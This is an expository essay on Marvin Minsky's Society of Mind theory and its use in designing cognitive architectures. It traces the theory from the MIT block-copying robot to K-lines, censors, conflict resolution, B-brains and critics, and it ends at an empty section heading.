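# Minsky's Society of Mind as a design principle for cognitive architectures

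## What Minsky proposed and where it came from

The Society of Mind is the theory that a mind consists of a great many simple processes, none of them intelligent, and that intelligence arises from the ways these processes switch one another on and off. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a computer scientist who helped start artificial-intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959, developed the theory with Seymour Papert in the 1970s and set it out in *The Society of Mind* (1986).

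Minsky meant the Society of Mind as an account of human minds. Engineers have also read it as advice to build artificial minds from many narrow programs, without expecting any of them to be clever, and to spend the effort on how the programs connect. This advice concerns a machine's cognitive architecture, which is the fixed set of memories, processes and connections within which the machine uses and changes its knowledge. The architecture constrains what the machine can do, much as a kitchen's stove, sink and layout constrain every meal, whatever recipes the cook has learned.

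### The block-copying robot

The theory came more from work on a robot than from psychology. In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students were trying to connect a television camera and a mechanical hand to a computer so that it could look at a structure of children's building blocks and build a copy from spare ones. The blocks were white and flat-sided, came in no fixed set of sizes, and often stood in front of one another. Many attempts failed. Winston reported in a March 1971 progress memo, *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot*, that copying had first worked only within the previous year.

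Patrick Winston, one of those students, also explained what had gone wrong. The group had hoped to write one good general program for each stage of the job and have an executive program run the stages in order. The first stage would turn about a million noisy brightness readings into a line drawing. Later stages would group the drawing's regions into solid objects, work out which object rested on which, calculate positions and sizes, and finally produce commands for the arm. The group could not make this work, and Winston doubted that anyone would, because the job had so many steps that even very good programs were unlikely to get through all of them without a mistake. For example, if fourteen programs run in a row and each gets its part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds less than half the time.

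The arrangement that replaced the row let a later program send work back to an earlier one. For example, the line finder often missed a faint edge, so two faces of a brick merged into a single region with a dent in its outline. A program nicknamed the bookkeeper flagged dented regions. Another program, written with typical bricks in mind, then estimated where a line should be, and a verifier examined that small strip of the picture with a test far too slow to run on the whole image. If the verifier found the line, the bookkeeper added it to the drawing.

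Narrow programs also helped general ones. At corners where the lines form a K, the four regions that meet usually belong to two blocks lying side by side, but the corner alone does not show which regions go together. The general program for grouping regions ignored such corners. A specialised program that could recognise only a fully visible brick would often find one of the two, which settled the pairing. The MIT group called this style of organisation heterarchy, as opposed to hierarchy, though Winston admitted that the term was still vague and described it as "an interacting community of processes" that included narrow experts, generalists and critics.

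In the section of the book titled *Easy Things Are Hard*, Minsky recalls that when the vision programs did badly, the group wrote others that used touch sensors in the robot's fingertips to check that a block was where it appeared to be. They wrote planning programs, then programs to make sure the robot carried out the plans, then programs to verify each step and correct mistakes. Even a rule that no child needs to be told, such as not taking a block out of the tower to add it to the same tower, needed its own mechanism. In the book's postscript, Minsky concluded that no single method ever worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone and had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

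That moral is sound within its limits, but the robot was modest evidence for it. In a companion memo, *What's What*, Winston described the robot as "occasionally capable of more or less routine copy efforts" and conceded that it contained only a few examples of heterarchy so far. He gave no success rates. Minsky remembered hundreds of little programs, but Winston listed fourteen modules, several of them substantial. One measured bricks that were partly hidden. Another planned the copy by simulating the removal of blocks from the original, one at a time, and then reversing the sequence. The group learned from experience that a dozen or so specialised programs could do the job when some of them could report problems back to others, and that programs run in a fixed sequence could not. The robot did not test the much larger claim that a whole mind consists of parts too simple to know anything.

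### From an abandoned draft to the book

Papert had come to MIT in 1963, after five years in Geneva studying child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget, and he and Minsky ran the artificial-intelligence laboratory together for about a decade. By December 1970 they were telling their sponsor, the US Defense Department's research agency ARPA, that the trouble with the robot was part of a general problem. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* said that programs no longer separated cleanly into parts such as pattern recognition, learning and planning, because events at one level kept requiring attention at others.

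*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to conversations between Minsky and Seymour Papert in the early 1970s. Push Singh, who worked with these ideas at MIT's Media Lab, contrasts them with the conventional view of the time. He quotes Allen Newell, another founder of AI, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net", carrying one context with it. Minsky and Papert had found that ordinary seeing and grasping involved more subtasks than such a problem solver could keep track of.

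Minsky and Papert tried to write a book together in the mid-1970s. They had a substantial draft by 1976 but never published it because, as Minsky later explained, the ideas were not mature enough. The passages that Singh reproduces already contain the central claim, that the powers of a mind come from interactions among agents and that "none of the Agents, by itself, has significant intelligence". The draft also compares thinking to a conversation with oneself, proposes that the participants really exist, and calls them "sub-persons". Some hold useful knowledge, some hold strategies for dealing with other agents, and some censor forbidden thoughts. This description makes it hard not to picture a committee of little people, an impression the finished theory had to overcome.

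By then Papert was moving towards education. In a 2011 interview, published as *Seymour Papert goes in a different direction*, Minsky recalled that they had realized early on that they would need "administrative theories" to explain how, in a large collection of mental resources, other levels of the mind kept any one resource from dominating the rest. Minsky kept working on that problem, while Papert wanted to test their ideas on real learners, and computers had become cheap enough for children to use.

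Minsky published the theory in pieces. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977), he asked how the simplicity of agents limits communication between different parts of one mind. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), he took up Freud's idea of mental censors and stressed the importance of knowledge about knowledge. He told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that when he gathered the theory into a book, he wanted a story with a plot but could not find one, so he wrote some 300 very short essays, each pointing to a few of the others.

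This form made the book easy to start reading at any page but hard to turn into a program. Minsky conceded in its *Glossary and Bibliography* that nobody had yet simulated the theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough and partly because older computers were too small and slow. Seventeen years later, Singh still found few attempts to implement much of the theory, which he blamed on its mechanical details being scattered through the text. Anyone who builds a system on the Society of Mind therefore has to supply much that Minsky left out, and the system's success or failure may be due to those additions.

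### Agents, agencies and the trouble with "society"

Minsky's running example is Builder, the part of a child's mind that stacks blocks into towers. In *The World of Blocks*, Builder switches on Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put, and these switch on others such as Move and Grasp. The chain ends at processes that work the muscles of the arm and fingers. Builder seems from outside to know how to make a tower, but none of its parts has that knowledge, since all they do is switch one another on and off.

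For Minsky, an agent is a part of a mind that is simple enough to understand without crediting it with intelligence. An agency is a group of agents that together do what none of them can do alone. The same thing can be either, depending on how closely one looks. Minsky's example is a car's steering wheel. A driver treats the wheel as an agency that changes the car's direction, without thinking about how it does so. A mechanic treats it as one agent among several. It turns a shaft, which turns a gear, which pulls a rod.

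The ban on intelligent agents keeps the theory from being circular. If Builder contained a clever little builder, the theory would explain nothing, because the little builder would itself need explaining. *The World of Blocks* compares this mistake to the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that had a man hidden inside it. Minsky's remedy is to replace any agent that seems to need to do something complicated with a group of agents that do simpler things, and to repeat this until none of the agents is intelligent.

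The word "society" is misleading because it suggests people, who can learn many different jobs. As Singh points out, agents are specialised, so a society of them has little in common with a human community. Agents also mostly don't share a language, and couldn't, because the less an agent does, the less likely it is that any of its signals corresponds to anything another agent does. Minsky makes this argument in *Internal Communication*, where he notes that Get and Put don't need to understand the signal from Add. It turns them on, and they do what they are wired to do.

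In *ONR Final Report 1988*, an account of the project for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) prefers "exploitation" to "cooperation", which is too strong a word for how agencies interact. Each agency uses others for their effects without access to how those effects are produced, much as a driver uses a steering wheel. Minsky knew that his title could mislead readers. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* he reserved "community" for groups of people to avoid suggesting that a mind resembles one, although both Winston's memo and the 1976 draft had used the word for the parts of a machine or a mind.

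Programmers in the 2020s also use "agent" for a program built around a large language model, with its own instructions, memory or tools. Each of these programs is far more capable than anything Minsky would have accepted as an agent. Even so, several of them can hold a discussion in English, which has revived the picture of agents as little people and makes the group look like a working society of mind. The term "language-model agent" distinguishes these programs from Minsky's agents.

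### Three positions

Every system with more than one process needs a control structure, an arrangement that determines which process runs next and which result is used. In a unified control structure, every choice the system makes passes through one decision procedure, much as a police officer at a junction directs every car. At a roundabout, by contrast, each driver gives way to nearby cars, and traffic flows without anyone directing it.

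People who design minds disagree about how much oversight a society of simple agents needs. Some hold that the right connections between neighbouring agents are enough to produce sensible behaviour, with nothing overseeing the whole. Others hold that the agents also need layers that monitor their work and redirect it when it goes wrong. A third position, which Newell's lone explorer anticipated, is that a mind needs one control structure. Newell and his colleagues later built an architecture called Soar along those lines.

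Minsky rejected this last view. His *Glossary and Bibliography* has an entry for the "single-agent fallacy", the idea that a person's decisions start from a single centre of control. It is harder to say which of the other two views he held. Some of his mechanisms are entirely local, such as the K-line, an agent that switches on a set of other agents that were active together before. Yet he also wrote of mental managers, agents that select or restrain other agents, and he told the Navy that without managing agencies the specialists would come into conflict over limited resources. The robot is similarly ambiguous. Its builders abandoned the fixed row of programs under an executive, but their replacement included a program that found fault with the output of others. Advocates of purely local control and advocates of supervising layers can therefore both cite it as a precursor.

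The positions differ on how agents settle what to do next. Minsky gives the example of picking up a cup of tea, where some agents keep hold of the cup, some keep it level, and some work towards a drink. Most of the time these agents do not interfere with each other. But drinking requires tilting the cup, so something has to make the balancing agents give way. It could be a direct connection between the balancing and drinking agents, a manager above them, or a central procedure that compares all the options.

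They also disagree about metacognition, a system's monitoring of its own thinking and its changes to that thinking in response. A reader does this when she notices that she has read the same paragraph three times without taking it in and starts to read aloud. Minsky assigned this job to a B-brain, a part of the mind that observes and influences another part, the A-brain, instead of the outside world. According to the *Glossary and Bibliography*, a B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself without understanding the problem the A-brain is working on. A B-brain that understands so little may not help much, and a separate part may be unnecessary if a system with one control structure can treat its own confusion as another problem to solve.

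The whole approach assumes that dividing a system improves it. Division lets each part use the method that suits its job, but the parts then have to exchange results and can get in one another's way. Minsky recognized that too many interactions between parts cause confusion and too much insulation causes incoherence. A fair test would compare an undivided system with a divided version of it, using the same total resources. The MIT group never ran that comparison on their robot. They had one design that failed and another that sometimes worked, and the two differed in much more than the number of parts.

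## The case for many simple agents with no single controller

Minsky argued for simple agents mostly by showing how abilities could be built from them. He took something a child can do, split it into parts too simple to be clever, and then added more parts as the task required them. The argument succeeds only if the added parts are as simple as the original ones and none of them controls all the others.

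### Builder and its missing parts

In the opening chapter of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky has Builder choose a place to start the tower, switch on Add, and decide whether the tower is high enough. Below Find, Get and Put, he includes See to deal with the eyes and Release to let go of a block.

This tree of switches could not build a real tower. *The World of Blocks* lists some of what is missing. See must recognise blocks of any colour and size, even when other things partly hide them. Move must guide the arm without hitting the tower or the child's face. Find must pass over blocks that are already holding the tower up, so a block's availability depends on what Builder is doing as well as on how the block looks. And if the tower sways, something has to work out whether a joint is crooked, the base is too narrow or the last block landed too hard.

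A tree that only turns agents on in order has no record of what worked last time, no way to keep track of a particular block while the arm moves, and nothing to prevent a bad move. Minsky's other mechanisms fill these gaps, and he tried to build them the same way, from agents that turn other agents on or off.

### Remembering by switching agents back on

The most common agent in the theory is the K-line, short for "knowledge-line". In *K-Lines*, a section of the book, Minsky describes it as a wire-like structure that connects itself to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea, so that it can turn them on again later. Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT, suggested picturing this as repairing a bicycle with red paint on your hands. Every tool you use will have red marks on it, so next time you can lay out all the red tools before you start. If you use other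 colours for other jobs, some tools will end up with several.

Suppose a child gets a tower to stand on a thick carpet by starting with the widest blocks and pressing each one down. A K-line that forms then connects to the agents that picked out wide blocks and the agents that pressed. The next time the child builds on a carpet, the K-line can turn on all these agents before the first block goes down, so the child's mind doesn't need to contain a statement like "use wide blocks on carpets".

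*K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979) introduced K-lines as a single answer to questions that theories of memory usually treat separately: how a mind represents, stores, retrieves and uses information. With K-lines, retrieval and use are almost the same event, because the agents start working as soon as a K-line activates them.

A K-line restores only part of an earlier state of mind. If it restored everything, a child building with new blocks would repeat the exact hand movements that suited the old ones and take up her goals from that day. Minsky therefore proposed that a mental process usually works within a limited range of levels, which he called a level-band. A K-line that reaches only the middle levels brings back the method, while the current situation determines the details and the purpose. Partial states can also combine, so a K-line for carpets and another for arches can be active at the same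 time.

Minsky himself pointed out a flaw in the paint scheme. A wrench that turned out not to fit also gets painted, so K-lines need some policy for leaving out what did not help. But Singh thinks K-lines should also preserve false starts, because they contain lessons that the final solution lacks. A K-line makes a memory easy to use once a mind has chosen it, but the mind needs other machinery to make that choice. Singh's list of open questions includes how a mind finds the right K-line for a new problem and how it adapts the old solution. Researchers in case-based reasoning, who write programs that solve problems by reusing records of old ones, later worked on these questions, and one of their early techniques came directly from K-lines.

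### Representing a block and keeping track of it

Minsky built two more families of agents from K-lines. Nemes represent things, and nomes control what happens to the representations. Singh compares them to a computer's data lines, which carry values, and its control lines, which determine what the machine does with those values, such as storing or loading them.

| Agent | What it does | An example from tower-building |
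|---|---|---|
| Polyneme | Turns on a different, learned response in each of several agencies | The signal for "brick" turns on a shape in one agency, a weight in another and a grip in a third |
| Microneme | Gives many agencies a small hint about the context | The feel of carpet makes ideas about wobbling slightly easier to turn on |
| Pronome | Controls a short-term memory for one role | One pronome keeps track of the block in the hand, and another keeps track of where it is going |
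| Isonome | Triggers the same operation in several agencies | When someone interrupts the child, every agency saves its current state |
| Paranome | Links pronomes in different representations, so that changing one changes the others | A new destination updates both the reach of the arm and the position on the floor |

Polynemes and isonomes both send one signal to many agencies. A polyneme's effects differ because each agency has learned its own response. An apple polyneme, for example, turns on one state in the agency for colour and another in the agency for taste, and no agency contains the whole idea of an apple. An isonome has a similar effect on every agency it reaches. According to the *Glossary and Bibliography*, the effects of nomes depend more on the brain's inherited structure than on experience.

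Builder particularly needs pronomes. A tree of switches can't distinguish putting a brick on an arch from putting an arch on a brick, because both use the same agents. Builder can tell them apart if one temporary memory holds the thing that moves and another holds its destination. A frame is a structure with places for such roles, and Minsky called a frame that describes a change from one situation to another a "trans-frame".

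Most pronomes connect to narrow memories, such as those for places or shapes. Minsky also proposed a few very general ones, called "IT" pronomes, that connect to most of the agencies in the brain. Singh explains that there may be only a few of these because each requires so many connections. They are a weak point in the case against central control, because if much of the mind depends on the same few memories, something has to determine what goes into them.

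### Goals without an agent that has them

Builder also needs a way to tell when it has finished. Minsky's general device for pursuing a goal is the difference-engine, which he took from the General Problem Solver, a 1957 program by Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon. *Difference-Engines* requires the engine to contain a description of the desired situation and subagents that are turned on by various differences between that description and the actual situation. Each subagent must act in a way that tends to reduce the difference that turned it on. *Intentions and Goals*, a section of Minsky's later book *The Emotion Machine*, adds a procedure of comparing the two situations, listing the differences, and dealing with the most serious one first.

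Suppose the goal is a straight tower of five blocks, and the present tower has three and leans. A difference-engine compares the present tower with the goal. If the lean ranks as more serious than the missing height, an agent that straightens the tower runs first. The tower then differs from the goal only in height, so Add runs until there are five blocks. If someone knocks one off, the engine detects the difference and Add runs again. The goal is only a stored description, though the behavior looks like determination to an observer. Minsky thought the difference-engine helped to avoid the single-agent fallacy because it allows one to talk about a goal without mentioning a person who has it.

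To compare the tower on the floor with the tower it aims to build, the engine seems to need two copies of the machinery that represents towers. Minsky suspected that brains avoid this duplication by "time blinking", which means activating the two states in quick succession and detecting which agents change.

Reducing differences can also leave an engine stuck short of its goal. If the second block is crooked, the child has to remove the third, which makes the tower shorter and so, in one respect, further from the goal. An engine that ranked height above straightness would never remove that block. The ranking is knowledge about towers, and the idea of a difference-engine does not explain where that knowledge comes from. Singh also notes that there is no single way to compare different representations, so there can be no single method for building these engines. He suggests reading Minsky as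 proposing a society of them at every level of the mind. In that case, Grasp might have its own small engine, which closes the fingers until the pressure matches a target.

### Knowing what not to do

The block-copying robot needed a mechanism to stop it from taking blocks out of the tower it was building. Minsky came to think that a great deal of knowledge is about what not to do, and he proposed two kinds of agents to hold it. MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides, quotes Minsky's book on how they differ. A suppressor waits until a bad idea occurs, then blocks the action until an alternative turns up. A censor acts earlier, intercepting the states of mind that usually come before the bad idea.

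In Builder, a suppressor might stop the hand just as Grasp is about to close it on a block that supports the tower. A censor might act earlier, while Find is still searching, and exclude the tower's blocks. The censor prevents the wasted reach, but it has to recognise all the situations that tend to lead to the mistake, while the suppressor only has to recognise the mistake itself. Minsky therefore described suppressors as easier to build and needing less memory, but much less efficient.

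He also suspected that agents like censors make up most of human memory. There is little evidence for this. A censor that works leaves no trace in behaviour, and Minsky thought psychologists had neglected the subject because it is hard to study what people do not think. That would explain the lack of evidence, but it doesn't support the claim. He also argued indirectly from humour: as Singh reports it, a person who laughs at a joke may be learning about a particular pitfall in ordinary reasoning. Engineers can use censors without accepting any of this, because a method that fails in known ways benefits from a record of those failures. Some failures, such as going round in circles, can occur with almost any method, and Minsky assigned those to the B-brain.

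### Settling conflicts without a judge

Builder is a kind of manager, because all it does is turn on other agents at the right time. In Minsky's theory, a manager need not be more intelligent than the agents below it, and it can hold little information about them. In his 1988 report to the Navy, Minsky argued that managing agencies have to work from summaries because the full details of the lower agents' activity would overwhelm them. For example, Add needs a signal that Get has finished, but not the position of each finger.

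With enough practice, a child may also stack blocks without the managing agents Get and Put, by following a script, which is a fixed sequence of actions. The script is faster, but Minsky noted that it leaves the child without access to alternatives when something goes wrong. On this view, managers make a mind more flexible but slower, so it can be worth bypassing them in familiar work.

Conflicts between agents are harder to handle. Minsky paired Builder with Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down. One simple way to resolve such a conflict is cross-exclusion, in which each agent in a group inhibits all the others, so that only one can stay active. If Builder has more support from other agents at that moment, it shuts Wrecker off, and no agent has to compare the merits of building and wrecking.

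Suppose Builder and Wrecker both work under an agent called Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If neither Builder nor Wrecker wins their conflict over a tower of blocks, the principle of non-compromise applies. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces the book's wording: the longer a conflict persists among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors. The long conflict therefore weakens Play, and the child soon leaves the blocks to look for food. Eat takes over without any information about towers, and no agent has to understand the dispute.

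Minsky named the principle after what it rules out, which is settling disputes between agents by averaging. A mind could settle many disputes this way, but the result is often useless. If one agent favours putting a block on the left-hand column and another favours the right-hand one, the average position is in the gap between them.

The glossary in Minsky's book gives another version of the principle, that when two agencies conflict, it may be best to ignore both and give control to a third, independent one. *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990) applies this to a program in which several rules fit a situation equally well. The program could pick the first rule on its list, but Minsky thought it better to bring in other expertise, such as a record of which method worked best in similar cases.

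Weakening Play requires only a connection that responds to trouble in the agencies below. This method is local but crude, and Minsky gave no rule for how quickly Play should weaken. If it weakens too fast, the child gives up every project at the first difficulty, and if it weakens too slowly, she sits between two columns with a block in her hand. Choosing a useful third agency is more intelligent because it relies on a more intelligent manager, which needs information about what the various agencies are good at.

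Minsky explains where managers get their knowledge by proposing that managers accumulate as a child grows. According to Papert's principle, some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways to manage skills the child already has. In the main example, Piaget poured water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one while children watched. Children of about five usually said that the tall glass held more, while children of about seven usually said that the amount was the same.

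Minsky explained the difference between younger and older children with a few agents that he called the Society-of-More. Tall responds to the higher water level, which suggests more water. Thin responds to the narrower glass, which suggests less. Confined responds to the fact that nobody added or removed any water. In the younger child, Tall has priority. The Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reproduces the account of the older child, who has two new administrators, Appearance and History. Appearance answers "more" when only Tall is active and "less" when only Thin is active. When both are active, Appearance gives no answer and History decides on the basis of Confined. The conflict between Tall and Thin disqualifies them both, as the principle of non-compromise recommends.

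This explanation shows that better organisation could produce the older child's answer without any new way of judging quantities. Piaget's experiment doesn't show that it happens this way, because the results would look the same if the older children had acquired a new concept of quantity. Minsky agreed that children also develop different kinds of reasoning.

### Communication between agents that share no language

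Agents lack a common language, and translating between them is harder than translating between human languages. A human translator narrows each word's many meanings down to one that both languages share. Simple agents, as Minsky points out in *Internal Communication*, have too few meanings for this. A signal inside See might correspond to an edge, and a signal inside Release to open fingers, so no narrowing will turn one into the other. This is a serious difficulty for the theory because it gets worse the more faithfully a designer follows Minsky's advice to keep agents simple.

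Minsky's theory largely avoids the need for agents to translate each other's signals. The agent Add, for example, just turns on Get. A K-line can connect two agencies that have nothing in common, because it records which agents were useful together before and doesn't depend on what their signals mean. Paranomes go further by keeping several representations synchronized, so the information an agency needs is often already there. Singh thinks this may be the most common form of communication in the theory, even though it involves no messages.

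Even agents that only turn one another on can need many wires. If any of 1,000 agents may need to turn on any of 1,000 others, giving each pair its own wire takes a million wires. In *Connection Lines*, Minsky describes a scheme that needs fewer wires, which Calvin Mooers invented in 1946. All the agents share one set of lines. Each sender excites its own random selection of them, and each receiver comes on only when every line in a particular selection is active. In Minsky's smallest example, there are ten lines and each sender excites five, which allows 252 different selections. But this small version can carry only one signal at a time. If several senders are active together, they excite nearly all the lines and turn on unintended receivers.

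More lines solve the problem. If there are 100 lines and each symbol uses ten of them, there are about 17 trillion possible patterns. With one line for each symbol, the same 100 lines could represent only 100 symbols.

Suppose three symbols are active. Each symbol leaves any given line unused with probability 0.9, so all three leave it unused with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and the chance that the line is active is 0.271. A fourth, absent symbol will appear to be present only if all ten of its lines are active, which has a probability of about 0.271¹⁰, or two in a million. This estimate treats the lines as independent, but three symbols can excite at most 30 lines, and an exact calculation gives a smaller chance, about 0.6 in a million.

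The system could use far fewer symbols than the 17 trillion possible patterns suggest. With 10,000 symbols and three active, some absent symbol would appear present less than one time in a hundred. With a billion symbols, hundreds of absent ones would appear present every time. The scheme also depends on most agents being quiet. With ten symbols active instead of three, the chance that any particular absent symbol appears present rises to about one in a hundred. Minsky's larger example has 10,000 lines, with each sender attached to about 50. Even with 100 senders active at once, he puts the chance of wrongly turning on a particular receiver at less than one in a trillion.

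Random lines greatly reduce the wiring, but they don't give signals a meaning. In the next section of the book, *Distributed Memory*, Minsky calls purely random wiring "a bad idea" because it would make it very hard for one agency to learn how to exploit another. If a line takes part in many unrelated signals, its activity alone is no guide to what is going on. He suspected that small groups of lines in the brain have local significance, and that these lines are the micronemes.

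That would make learning easier, but it would also change the calculation. If the patterns for "brick" and "book" share lines that have come to represent flatness, they overlap much more than random patterns would, and the system will confuse them more often. This may be acceptable, since confusing a brick with a book does less harm when building a tower than confusing a brick with a ball.

Minsky proposed that large agencies use something closer to language when they need to exchange more than a pattern of active lines. The sending agency rebuilds its idea step by step and produces a signal for each step, and the receiving agency carries out a corresponding step in its own terms. Singh observes that this works only if the two agree well enough on what the signals mean. The upper levels therefore still need the shared conventions Minsky had hoped to avoid, though agencies there are large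 enough to have them.

### Why use many methods

Minsky's 1990 essay argues against basing a mind on one good principle, which someone could still prefer after accepting that all these mechanisms are workable. Its title refers to a division in AI between "neat" researchers, who looked for a few clean principles, and "scruffy" ones, who combined whatever worked. Minsky argued that a mind needs neat methods and a good deal of scruffy machinery to connect them.

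Minsky began with the failures of particular methods. In formal logic, a statement about all blocks applies to every block, but in ordinary life nearly every such statement has exceptions. For example, a block can support another block unless it is a wedge or is made of wet cardboard. Programs built from if-then rules seem to avoid this problem because the programmer can add a rule for each exception. He observed that this usually works well at first, but that each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways.

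Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, had different weaknesses. They combined evidence by adding numbers, and a sum doesn't show what each number contributed. This made it hard for other parts of a system to use a network's knowledge except through its output. Minsky also argued that a network whose parts all interact can't do many separate things at once.

These were reasonable criticisms of the programs that existed in 1990, and they support a mixture of methods better than they support any one method, but some no longer hold. Minsky wrote that neural networks could not be expected to handle, in general, the phrases within phrases of ordinary language. Large language models are neural networks, and they do this routinely. That supposed limitation is no longer a reason to mix methods, though a network that has learned to handle language may have developed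 specialised parts of its own.

The essay's more durable argument rests on the variety of ordinary problems. Minsky thought that hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" produces thoughts that include a picture of the scene, the feel of handing something over, the usual sequence of events in giving, and assumptions about Mary's and Jack's motives. Each of these makes different questions easy to answer. Even judging whether two things are alike depends on the purpose, so no fixed measure of similarity works for every purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good to sit in, but if one is much heavier, they are very different to someone who has to carry them upstairs.

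Minsky concluded that hard problems require several representations, and that a system with only one cannot recover when that one fails. The second point is a strong practical argument, but it depends on the methods failing in different situations. If the agents that plan, stack and check the tower all rely on the agent See, and See misses a block, having three methods helps little. Switching methods also requires a way to detect when the current one is stuck.

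Minsky marked where his argument became speculative. He called the idea that brains keep different representations in different agencies "our conjecture". The examples show that a mind benefits from having several ways to represent a situation, but one mechanism might produce them all. He also suspected that three agencies jointly control the paranomes in human minds: one for long-range planning, one that can reason semi-formally and restate problems in language, and one that censors based on past failures. If so, a mind without a single controller would still have a small group of unusually powerful agencies near the top.

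The claim that agencies need few connections between them is also a conjecture. Minsky expected knowledge to collect in specialised clumps, densely connected inside but sparsely connected to each other, and wrote that his reasons suggested this but did not prove it. In the Navy report he admitted that he had no formal theory of when it would be true, and offered an analogy. Claude Shannon had proved that, in general, circuits for computing a yes-or-no answer from several yes-or-no inputs must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Engineers don't meet this problem in practice, because the functions they care about are nearly always built from simpler ones. Minsky thought that useful knowledge might be similar. This is plausible, but it assumes that what is worth knowing divides neatly into parts, which is close to what he was trying to establish.

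The essay rests on an appeal to biology. Minsky thought AI researchers had wrongly taken physics as their model and looked for a few laws that explain everything. He argued that the brain consists of thousands of specialised systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. This is good evidence that a mind made of many different parts can work, but weaker evidence that a mind has to be made that way, because evolution can only modify what already exists, whereas an engineer can start again.

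The Navy report gives an example of how evolution's history can constrain a design. Suppose a gene produces a substance with one role in the heart and another in the brain. Any change that improves one organ will probably harm the other, so neither can easily improve. An accidental duplication of the gene can remove this constraint, because one copy can keep the old function while the other changes. Minsky used this example to argue that parts need insulation from one another to improve separately. But it also suggests that some of the brain's complexity is a way around earlier evolutionary accidents, which a designed mind might not have.

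Minsky also considered the opposite plan of building one huge network that learns everything by itself. He accepted that this was possible in principle, since human brains came out of a single enormous process of trial and error. But he objected that this process took a billion years and the lives of an immense number of animals. The strength of his objection depends on how far engineers can reduce the time and number of trials the search needs.

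Minsky found that each addition to a rule-based program may interact badly with what is already there. A society of agents has the same problem, though he described it less directly. Insulating agencies from one another reduces the problem, but agencies that use one another can't be completely insulated. He expected both brains and artificial minds to need elaborate checks and balances, with each agency supervised by several others. He was "willing to bet" that many of the brain's organs are largely involved in regulating others, although he acknowledged that nobody yet knew much about what most of them do.

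## The case for adding layers that watch and redirect the agents

Cross-exclusion can settle whether Builder or Wrecker acts, and a difference-engine can keep Builder going until the tower is tall enough. Neither helps a child who keeps balancing a wide block on a narrow one, watches it fall, and starts again. On each attempt, the agents respond correctly to a tower that is too short. The mistake is repeating a method that has failed, and agents that respond only to blocks cannot detect the repetition. Minsky's remedy was to have some agents deal with other agents.

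### The B-brain

One such agency is the B-brain, which watches the A-brain instead of the outside world. In *B-Brains*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky suggests that B might stop A when A repeats itself, push it towards a broader view when it is lost in details, or push it towards specifics when it is too vague.

Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without mastering the client's profession. In the falling-block example, B might detect that the same agents have activated in the same order five times in a row, and suppress the one that keeps choosing the wide block. B can do this without any concept of balance, and Find then has to pick a different block.

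The same ignorance can lead B to interrupt useful work. Adding a long column of numbers also means repeating a few steps many times, and B might mistake this for being stuck in a loop. Minsky thought this could be why some people find such work boring. To distinguish the sum from the falling tower, B would need some measure of progress, such as how many numbers are left, which requires information about A's goal. Minsky also warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely.

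A B-brain that knows nothing about the task is therefore most useful for detecting problems in the A-brain. It can break a loop, but it can provide only crude guidance on what the A-brain should do instead.

### Critics and selectors

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky gave the monitors more knowledge. A critic recognises a particular kind of trouble, and a selector then turns on a different way of thinking, which means a different set of agents. *Thinking* (Minsky, 2005), a draft of the book's seventh chapter, gives some sample rules. They call for reasoning by analogy if a problem seems familiar, describing it differently if it seems unfamiliar, dividing it into parts if it is too difficult, and asking another person for help if nothing else works.

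Selectors developed out of K-lines. Critics partly explain how a mind finds the right K-line for a new problem, because the kind of obstacle determines which agents turn on next.

In *Computing commonsense*, Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004) describe such an episode step by step. A simulated robot called Blue has stacked two blocks and needs a third. It tries to grab a nearby blue block but can't reach it, even with its arm fully extended. One critic detects that the current method has completely failed, and another finds no method for reaching the block from where Blue is standing. A selector then switches Blue to a social way of thinking. The newly active agents work out that a second robot, Pink, is close enough to reach the block and would lose little by helping. Blue says that it can't reach the block and points to it.

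Pink was there from the start, but its position didn't matter to the agents planning an arm movement. Changing the active agents changed which facts mattered. The episode illustrates what the design was supposed to do, not what a running program did.

Several critics often respond to the same obstacle. Minsky lists simple ways to choose among them, such as following the one with the highest priority or the most specific advice. Singh and colleagues suggest adding up the critics' support for each selector. For example, if one critic gives three points to looking for a stick to extend Blue's reach, and two others each give two points to asking for help, asking for help is chosen with four points to three.

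Minsky expected simple policies like these to fail in complicated situations, so he added critics that respond to the state of other critics. If too many are active, the system should describe the problem in more detail, and if too few are, more abstractly. Minsky also drew on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of solutions that came to him after long periods of unconscious work. He argued that a mind has to switch off enough of its usual critics during such periods to avoid rejecting too many ideas.

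New critics can come from success as well as failure. Minsky thought that after solving a hard problem, a person should ask what had kept her from finding the answer sooner. She could then form a critic that recognises that type of problem and connect it to a selector for the strategy that worked. Remembering the answer helps only if the same question comes up again.

Minsky's evidence from real people was thin. He discussed Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had lost parts of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. Elliot still seemed intelligent, but if someone asked him to sort documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or deciding whether to arrange them by date, size or subject. He also showed almost no emotion. Damasio suggested that this loss of emotion had contributed to Elliot's poor decisions. Minsky suggested instead that the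 operation had damaged critics that would normally have made Elliot move on, and that without them he could no longer enter the states that other people recognise as emotions. The case fits both explanations, but it does show that someone can keep most of his abilities and lose much of his capacity to switch between them.

### Six levels

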